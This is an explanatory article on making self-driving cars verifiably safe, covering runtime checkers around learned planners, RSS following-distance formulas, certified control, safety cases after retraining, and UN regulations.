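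Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company statement from August 2026, describes the industry's early systems as collections of specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians, one to track cars and one to recognise when a light turned green. Waymo calls this "modular spaghetti" and considers it unmaintainable at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors". It also uses models that combine images and language for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic after a crash.

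Waymo has more driverless experience than almost any other company, so its account deserves some weight. But the statement doesn't compare crash rates or development costs for the old and new designs. Waymo also argues against a pure end-to-end system, because such a system's decisions are hard to understand, and keeps a separate validation layer that checks proposed paths.

Tesla moved from a modular system to an end-to-end one several years ago, reportedly because the modular system was hard to scale. The source is a journalist's article, Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, not a statement by Tesla. In the same article, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says end-to-end training appeals to companies because they need fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to write the code that connects modules. He expects it to get the first 90% of a robotaxi working with much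 less effort, but he considers it dangerous. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, warns that finding the cause of a malfunction becomes almost impossible in an end-to-end system.

Developers can decide separately whether a system is modular and whether it is learned, although these accounts often contrast the two. A modular system can consist largely of learned modules, with networks for perception, prediction and even planning, and Waymo's fewer, larger models are still separate. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance article describes modular software as hard-coded rules, which fits some planners but not the perception in most current cars. It also suggests that even companies with supposedly end-to-end systems probably keep deterministic algorithms for some tasks.

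Mathias Pillin, Bosch's chief technology officer for mobility, told a conference that the company keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together, and that the interfaces adapt during training. According to Yoshida, Pillin had no good answer when someone in the audience asked how interpretable those interfaces were. If training can change what a number passed between two blocks means, engineers can't assume that it still represents the distance to a lorry, so they can no longer verify it against a surveyor's measurement.

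## Placing deterministic checks around a learned driver

If training can change what the numbers inside a learned driver mean, engineers can still check the path that comes out of it. They do this with a runtime checker, a separate part that examines each proposed action while the car drives. The sequence repeats several times a second:

1. The learned planner proposes a path and a speed for the next few seconds.
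2. The checker compares the proposal with explicit limits, such as a minimum gap to each reported object, the edge of the road and the available grip.
3. If the proposal passes, the car follows it.
4. If it fails, a simpler fallback takes over, often by braking in the current lane.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and it is also used in aircraft. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) give the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

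The checker has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If the fallback is braking, the switch must come before the car leaves the safe set from the barrier-function proof. Switching back needs some margin, or a car close to the limit could keep alternating between the learned driver and the fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the fallback takes over as soon as the safety condition fails and returns control only when the car meets the condition with some margin.

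### Why a path is easier to check than to find

A planner has to search a huge number of possible paths, but a checker only has to check one. If the path has 40 points and the car predicts the positions of 30 objects at each point, the checker makes 1,200 distance comparisons. Engineers can prove that the code for those comparisons is correct without knowing how the planner found the path.

The checker's small size matters because proofs about software take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues mention seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Verifying it took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

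The checker's comparisons are only as accurate as its object list. In a standard Simplex design, the checker gets this list from the same perception software as the planner, so that software belongs to the trusted base, the set of parts that must all work for the safety guarantee to hold. The checker must also make assumptions about what other drivers will do, because no path is safe against every action others could take.

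### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules that Mobileye published in 2017 to make those assumptions explicit. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The aim is that a car following the rules never causes a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from hitting it.

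The first rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, with deceleration B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, might be accelerating with acceleration a during that time, and then brakes with deceleration of at least b.

If the rear car starts at speed v_r, it travels v_rρ + ½aρ² before it brakes. Its speed has then risen to v_r + aρ, so it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. The front car, which starts at speed v_f, stops in v_f²/2B. The gap has to cover the difference:

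d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the two stopping positions is enough because the rules assume the front car can brake harder than the rear one. After the cars reach equal speed, the rear car is faster until both stop, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.25 metres before braking and reaches 31 m/s, then needs another 80.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds of travel. Mobileye compares the rule with the advice to new drivers to stay 2 to 3 seconds behind, which is 60 to 90 metres at this speed.

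When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof starts with a safe gap and moves step by step through time, showing that each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response ends in a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. The checker can calculate a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest one, so it doesn't have to consider combinations of vehicles.

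### Safety against traffic flow

Each number in the formula is a choice. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the most cars that could use a lane if all were 5 metres long, drove at 30 m/s and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 39 m | 2,450 |
| The rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 82 m | 1,240 |
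| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| The front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 20 m | 4,260 |
| The front car stops instantly | 95 m | 1,080 |

Traffic flow is highest when the rear car's gap is based on gentler braking by the front car, but the front car may brake harder than assumed. If the gap is 20 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at a closing speed of about 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover this case because its braking assumption would be false. A gap of 80 or 90 metres, however, encourages other drivers to cut in.

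*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that regulators should set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others. Mobileye suggests that one country might require longer gaps while another prioritizes fitting in with traffic. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard already uses RSS to define minimum safe distances.

### Making the main system supply the evidence

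RSS takes the positions of other vehicles as given. MIT researchers, working with the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais, developed certified control to try to remove perception from the trusted base.

Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions over a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a checker with its own perception can't meet all three goals. A simple checker that brakes after a few close laser returns will brake for snowflakes, while one that requires many may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle solves both problems but is hard to verify.

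In certified control, the main system does the difficult work and gives the checker a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to include but can't alter or invent them.

To drive straight on, the main system submits a set of lidar points. Each point is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker tests three things:

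- Every point is at least one stopping distance away.
- The points reach the edges of a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

If the certificate passes, an obstacle that is both taller and wider than the permitted gaps can't be within the stopping distance. The main system can use any method to remove snowflakes. If it also removes a real branch, the certificate has a hole and the checker rejects it.

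The permitted gap determines how small an obstacle the guarantee can rule out. *Certified Control*, an earlier paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues with the same main title, describes a setting that rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which it gives as the stopping distance from 70 mph. That setting would rule out a car ahead but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap would require more lidar points and more time to check them.

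### What the experiments showed

Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the checker correctly accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When they changed the main system so that it wrongly discarded plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the checker rejected its certificates.

The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system. It was this short partly because the main system sorted the lidar points first. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that a version of the checker met its specification and used an automated solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

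These tests show that the mechanism works on a model car, but they don't measure the rate of missed hazards or false rejections. The guarantee doesn't cover a tall, very thin pole that fits between the points, and the checker treats a paper bag like a falling rock. If a bug prevents the main system from producing a valid certificate, the car will brake on an empty road.

Lane markings are harder to certify. Chow and colleagues applied a second checker to recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The checker tested whether the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. It caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and a car at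 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres in that time. Chow and colleagues call this too slow for production but expect optimisation to make it fast enough.

A faster computer would not solve the underlying problem. A laser return is physical evidence of empty space, but a painted line marks a lane only by convention.

### How companies combine rules and learning

At an industry event in September 2026, NVIDIA product director Matt Cragun described a "classical" stack and a "reasoning" stack that run side by side. Each produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one, according to the Japanese event report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026). In its own safety report, NVIDIA recommends surrounding generative AI with guardrails and good estimates of uncertainty.

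A car with two stacks can follow the second stack's path when the learned stack fails, so it doesn't have to stop. But the arbitration layer may have to choose between two paths that both look acceptable, which is harder than testing one path against a limit. If both stacks rely on the same faulty sensor data, both paths may be wrong.

GM adds structure inside the learned driver as well as rules around it. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a design in which shared networks process the sensor data and further networks turn the result into readable tracks and maps. A path generator uses both kinds of information, and guardrails then check that the path obeys physics, stays within drivable space and keeps safety margins. Agarwal, who directs GM's work on onboard autonomy, thinks it isn't enough to put guardrails around a purely end-to-end model, because the model remains hard to inspect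 and validate.

The readable outputs should make it easier to see why the car swerved. However, the guardrails can use the same perception outputs as the path generator. If the shared networks miss a pedestrian, the path generator may produce a path towards the pedestrian and the guardrails may fail to reject it. Agarwal gives no figures for how often the guardrails intervene or what they miss.

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, also combines a learned planner with fixed rules.

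Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based. The layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to test paths against physical limits and traffic laws, so it is not a purely deterministic check like the one Jackson and colleagues proved correct. The limits may be explicit, but engineers would also have to show that the learned parts apply them correctly. However, a learned checker may be able to assess situations that can't be described in 32 lines of code.

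Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said at the same Japanese event that most developers now combine rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judging situations, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special.

### What a checker gains and costs in simulation

*AutoAgent0* (2026) places a rule-based checker around SparseDriveV2, a learned driver, and tests the combination on simulated routes that include rare hazards. The table shows how the results changed as the design gained more parts.

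| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With a rule-based checker | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With corrected object data as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The full system with true object positions | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The checker alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, which strongly supports the design. But slightly fewer routes succeeded, because rejecting a dangerous path doesn't give the car a better one.

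### Objects missing from the list

A checker that uses the planner's object list will approve a path into an object missing from that list. In the Tesla crash where the perception system mistook a white trailer for sky, a perfect following-distance rule would have made no difference.

Engineers can give the checker a simpler detector of its own. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar method that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

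y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the method would guarantee detection of a 50 cm obstacle only within 40 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car would then have to stay below about 69 km/h to be sure of stopping. The car brakes if this detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned perception missed.

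The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues note that it also holds for objects moving away, which makes it useful on motorways, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Certified control differs in that missing evidence counts against the path, so a black tyre that returns no laser light would leave a gap in the certificate. But a beam that meets nothing within range also returns no light, so engineers would need a way to distinguish the tyre from an open road. Neither method can find a child hidden behind a van. RSS deals with such cases by requiring caution where visibility is limited.

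Better perception would prevent some collisions, but not all. Giving *AutoAgent0* the true positions of all objects reduced collisions from 0.145 to 0.110 per route, so about three-quarters of them remained.

### Needless braking

The earlier example allowed one false stop per 100,000 hours. A checker that tests ten paths a second makes 3.6 billion checks in that time, so if every false rejection stops the car, it can wrongly reject only one path in 3.6 billion. Engineers could require three rejections in a row before the car brakes, but this delays real braking by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 30 m/s. It also helps little when falling snow causes the same error on every check.

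A cautious checker can reduce a car's progress. In simulated tests on 160 routes, adding RSS braking to SparseDriveV2 raised the average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%, or about 13 fewer routes. *AutoAgent0* ran each route only once for this comparison, so chance could account for part of the difference.

In the version with corrected object data but no recovery manoeuvres, the checker found no acceptable path 54 times per kilometre. Adding recovery manoeuvres reduced this to 20 times per kilometre. These figures include both necessary and unnecessary interventions, and the routes were chosen for their hazards, so they don't indicate how often a car would brake unnecessarily on ordinary roads.

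Bansal and colleagues reduce needless braking by letting the checker use the learned system's lane estimate. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee when obstacle detection is the only part that fails.

A checker that uses the lane estimate leaves more risk than one that ignores it when lane and obstacle detection both fail. If each error has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection in the system, the chance of a system failure is 62.5% with a checker that uses the estimate, 50% with one that ignores it, and 75% without a checker. Bansal and colleagues treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, but in their test system one end-to-end model supplies both from the same sensors, so a single cause, such as glare, could affect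 both.

They also propose sending the planner the limit its path broke and requesting another path before the fallback takes over. This seems an easy improvement, as long as the checker tests the new path and waiting for it leaves enough time to brake.

### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a false alarm makes a car brake at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s on a motorway. A driver following 30 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first at a closing speed of about 32 km/h. Under RSS, the driver behind would be at fault for following too closely, but the people in both cars could still be hurt.

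If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres. The fallback should therefore brake gently when the checker has only weak evidence of a distant hazard, and brake fully only for a clear, close one. But a gentle stop from 30 m/s takes 225 metres and may leave the car stopped in a lane with moving traffic. *Argus* (2025) mentions earlier work on fallbacks that park the car in a safe area instead.

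A fallback that moves the car needs its own perception and planning. If it misperceives the scene, it can cause harm, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. In simulation, *AutoAgent0* completed more routes with recovery manoeuvres such as creeping forward, reversing and driving around an obstacle, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route.

*AutoAgent0* also uses a language model to choose the manoeuvre, which can take seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a car stuck behind a blockage but not for one approaching a hazard at speed. A fast, simple fallback still has to bring the car into a safe state first.

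### Rules that physics does not contain

A car can run a red light at an empty junction or drive the wrong way down an empty street without breaking any physical limit. It can also follow a physically safe path towards the wrong place, for example by staying in the left lane and missing its exit.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested faulty high-level commands in a simulator. Checks that covered only physical safety didn't detect them. A checker predicted where each command would lead and rejected those that would make the journey impossible, which improved the rate of successful journeys.

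Engineers can add traffic laws to the checker, as Waymo has done. But a rule about red lights requires the checker to recognise traffic lights, and the rule needs an exception for when a police officer waves the car through. Each addition makes the checker harder to verify and brings back the problem that certified control was meant to avoid.

Using two checkers makes sense. A small one that engineers have proved correct can enforce stopping distances and have direct access to the brakes. A larger one, possibly with learned parts, can check for traffic violations and route errors and request another path from the planner. An error in the larger checker may make the car hesitate at a junction, but it won't trigger an emergency stop on a motorway.

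## Judging the safety case and re-verifying after a change

Someone outside the development team has to decide whether the proofs, component tests, risk calculations and runtime checkers together show that the car is fit for the road. Developers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A modular safety case divides the argument into the same modules as the car, so a reviewer can follow it from a claim about the whole vehicle down to the tests of each module.

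### Following a claim down to its evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its car, driving on dry city streets at up to 54 km/h, will have at most one avoidable collision with a pedestrian per 10 million km. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once per 1,000 km, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. The developer divides this allowance among the modules and keeps some of it for failures that arise between them. Each row of the table, which shows an invented case, includes a problem that a reviewer might find.

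| Claim | Evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the path at most once per 1,000 km | Recordings of 50,000 km of local driving | All the recordings come from the school holidays |
| Perception fails in at most 1 encounter in 20,000 | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | 3,000 approaches support only 1 in 1,000 |
| Planning fails in at most 1 in 50,000 | A proof that the car brakes in time | The proof assumes that no pedestrian vanishes from the object list for more than 0.2 seconds, and perception doesn't guarantee this |
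| The brakes fail in at most 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 stops on a test rig | The rig had new brake pads |
| Failures between modules occur in at most 1 in 50,000 | 200 track runs with the finished car | 200 runs support only about 1 in 67 |

The reviewer can use the 3/r rule to show that the perception and track tests are too small. To find the other problems, the reviewer has to check that something in the case supports each assumption, such as another module's guarantee, a limit on the operational design domain or a measurement. This check would have exposed the unconfirmed assumption about grip in the braking budget. Engineers who didn't build the module should do the checking, since its own team may not notice an assumption it has always relied on.

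Missing failure modes are harder to find. One method is to check which part of the safety case would cover each crash that has already happened. For example, a list of failure modes that includes only missing, late, false and inaccurate reports has no obvious place for the loss of movement history in the Tempe crash. The misclassified impact in the Cruise crash suggests another entry for the list.

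The reviewer also needs to know which properties engineers tested only in the assembled car. Message timing and changes of operating mode are likely examples. If no contract covers such a property, engineers can't tell which later changes would invalidate the test results, even if the tests are good.

### A retrained pedestrian detector

Suppose the developer retrains the pedestrian detector and changes nothing else in the car. The share of frames in which the detector misses a visible pedestrian falls from 2% to 1%. Its contract still requires it to report a pedestrian in plain view by the time the car is 40 metres away, and then to miss that pedestrian in no more than 2% of frames.

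| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and the lane-keeping proof | Survive, if the detector can't disturb these modules through a shared computer or data bus |
| The number of pedestrians the car meets | Survives |
| The planner's proof | Survives only if the new detector satisfies all its assumptions |
| Detection rates, position errors and false reports | Engineers must measure them again, separately for each important condition |
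| The detector's computing time | Engineers must measure it again on the car's own computer |
| Joint misses with a second sensing channel | Engineers must count them again, since the two channels may now miss the same people |
| Tests of the assembled car | Engineers must repeat those in which the detector's output affects the result |

Engineers need separate results for each condition because a detector can improve on average while getting worse in one of them. Suppose the test set contains 9,900 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users. The old detector misses 198 people on foot and 2 wheelchair users, while the new one misses 80 and 20. Total misses fall from 200 to 100, but the share of wheelchair users missed rises from 2% to 20%.

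Replaying old recordings through the new detector saves a lot of driving, but the recordings are weaker evidence if the developer also uses them to choose between versions. Suppose the test is 3,000 approaches with no missed pedestrians. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries twenty such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The final test therefore needs recordings that were not used in training or selection.

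The new detector can also meet its contract and still make the car more dangerous. Suppose the old detector's misses were scattered at random and the camera delivers ten frames a second. Three misses in a row would then begin about once in 125,000 frames, or once every three and a half hours with a pedestrian in view, so the engineers let the planner delete any object missing for three frames in a row. The new detector misses half as many frames, but in runs of ten, perhaps when an umbrella covers someone's head. Such a run happens once per 1,000 frames, or every 100 seconds, so the planner loses pedestrians about 125 times as often as before.

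At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane and stands there when the car is 38 metres away, just as a run of missed frames begins. The next report comes one second later, when the car is 23 metres away, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. If the run had been a single missed frame, the car would have travelled only 1.5 metres before the next report and stopped with 10 metres to spare.

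Testing the detector against its contract doesn't reveal this problem. Rerunning the planner's old tests doesn't either, because their object lists contain the old detector's errors. Engineers have to feed the new detector's output to the planner and compare the lengths of the gaps as well as their total. They should then add a limit on gap length to the contract. The reviewer of the original case could have requested this limit after seeing the unsupported assumption in the planner's proof.

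### Safety cases for end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system has no detector contract to check. If developers retrain the whole network to recognise wheelchair users better, its behaviour at roundabouts may change too. Two papers from 2025 try to give such systems a structured safety case anyway.

*HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) adapts two standard methods, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. The second method lists the ways each part can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The paper applies both methods to an unbuilt design that combines parts of two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD.

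One failure in the analysis is a phantom pedestrian caused by quantisation, which means storing a network's numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller hardware. Pitale and colleagues scored this failure 9 for severity, 7 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores to get 252. They then proposed a monitor that recognises uncertain predictions and lowered the detection score to 1, which reduced the total to 63.

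The scores come from expert judgement, and Pitale and colleagues report no experiment showing that the monitor detects phantom pedestrians that well. If the monitor's detection score were 2, the result would be 126. In all eight examples, only the detection score improves. This is odd for measures such as cleaning the training data, which should make failures rarer rather than easier to detect.

The paper shows that engineers can extend a failure analysis inside an end-to-end design instead of treating the design as one box. But they need access to its internal structure, and the internal parts have no contracts to test them against. Pitale and colleagues also add a rule-based safety evaluator and an arbitrator outside the learned planner, much like the mixed designs already in development.

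*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the safety argument by development process instead of by parts of the car. It builds on Assurance 2.0, which adds "defeaters" (explicit reasons a claim might be false) to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. The framework has 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service. For each stage, it covers the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and the quality of the evidence about each of these. A full case has at least 150 parts.

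Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the British company Wayve, filled in three areas for Wayve's AV2.0, which uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. The areas were the requirements documents, the test staff and the methods for monitoring cars after release. The evidence that a test manager is suitable, for example, is a CV and a report that checks the manager's qualifications and experience.

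This shows that a team can organise a safety case for an end-to-end system in this way, but not that the car is safe, because a car can miss pedestrians even if its test manager is competent. The claim that the framework covers everything relevant remains untested, and the published worksheets have columns for claims and evidence but none for defeaters. Chen and colleagues leave diagramming software and most of the work on quantifying confidence for later.

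After a change, Chen and colleagues' framework requires an impact assessment, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, and an updated safety case. Evidence about staff and tools would mostly remain valid after retraining. They give no worked example showing how much of the evidence about driving would also remain valid, and for a single network the cautious assumption is that very little would.

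### What the standards and UN rules require

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to Pitale and colleagues, it requires safety analysis in every phase of development but offers only non-binding guidance on existing techniques and has no provisions specific to large general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues list other elements of the document, including defined boundaries for AI components, checks on training and test data, and monitoring while the car drives. A developer could presumably draw one boundary around an entire end-to-end network, so these elements don't require separate perception and planning modules.

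UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics the case must address but doesn't prescribe an architecture.

The UN rules have more legal force. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries voted on 24 June 2026 to add identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement then decides what to incorporate through its own process.

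As of late 2026, the rules for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough members object within six months of being notified. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Both sets of rules require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, reports that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, have an audited safety management system, and monitor their cars in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft, regulators could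 judge whether a simulation was suitable and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The UN rules do not appear to require a modular design. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who co-wrote the Assurance 2.0 framework paper, calls them "technology neutral". A proposed amendment from June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for example with redundancy or a fallback, but they could do this with or without a modular design.

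This could change, as the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments. The agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems.

### What road records can settle

Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles. At the US death rate from the mileage calculation, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.2 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo had no deaths, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would match that record 11% of the time. If Waymo had one death, such a fleet would do at least as well 36% of the time. Human death rates may also be lower on the city streets where Waymo operates than on US roads as a whole, which would reduce the expected number of deaths and weaken the comparison further.

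Injuries are common enough to compare. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark implies about 150 injuries over 200 million miles for human drivers, so chance would be very unlikely to explain a fleet having only 75. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles. They found significantly fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks. They also found fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that result is less precise because such crashes are rarer. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the study is too small to compare fatal crash rates.

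The total also combines many versions of the software. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software after ten weeks. Human drivers would have about 31 injuries over those 40 million miles, but only 0.4 deaths. That could be enough data to show a large increase in injuries after a detector is retrained, but not a moderate increase in deaths.

These records also can't show whether modular systems are safer than end-to-end ones. Waymo uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, along with large learned models and a separate validation layer. Its results can't be credited to any one of these, and they don't measure the safety of a car made only of deterministic modules. A rival with an end-to-end network may also use fewer sensors, drive without detailed maps and operate on different roads.

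Supervision can even give the car with worse software fewer crashes. Suppose a supervised car makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and its driver corrects 95% of them, while a driverless car makes one, which nobody corrects. If every uncorrected error causes a crash, the supervised car crashes half as often.

A fair test would run both kinds of software in identical cars, with the same sensors and maps, and randomly assign one to each route. Even then, if one system caused 0.2 injuries per million miles and the other 20% fewer, each would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one caused half as many injuries as the other, about 190 million miles each would be enough, provided that neither developer changed the software during the test.
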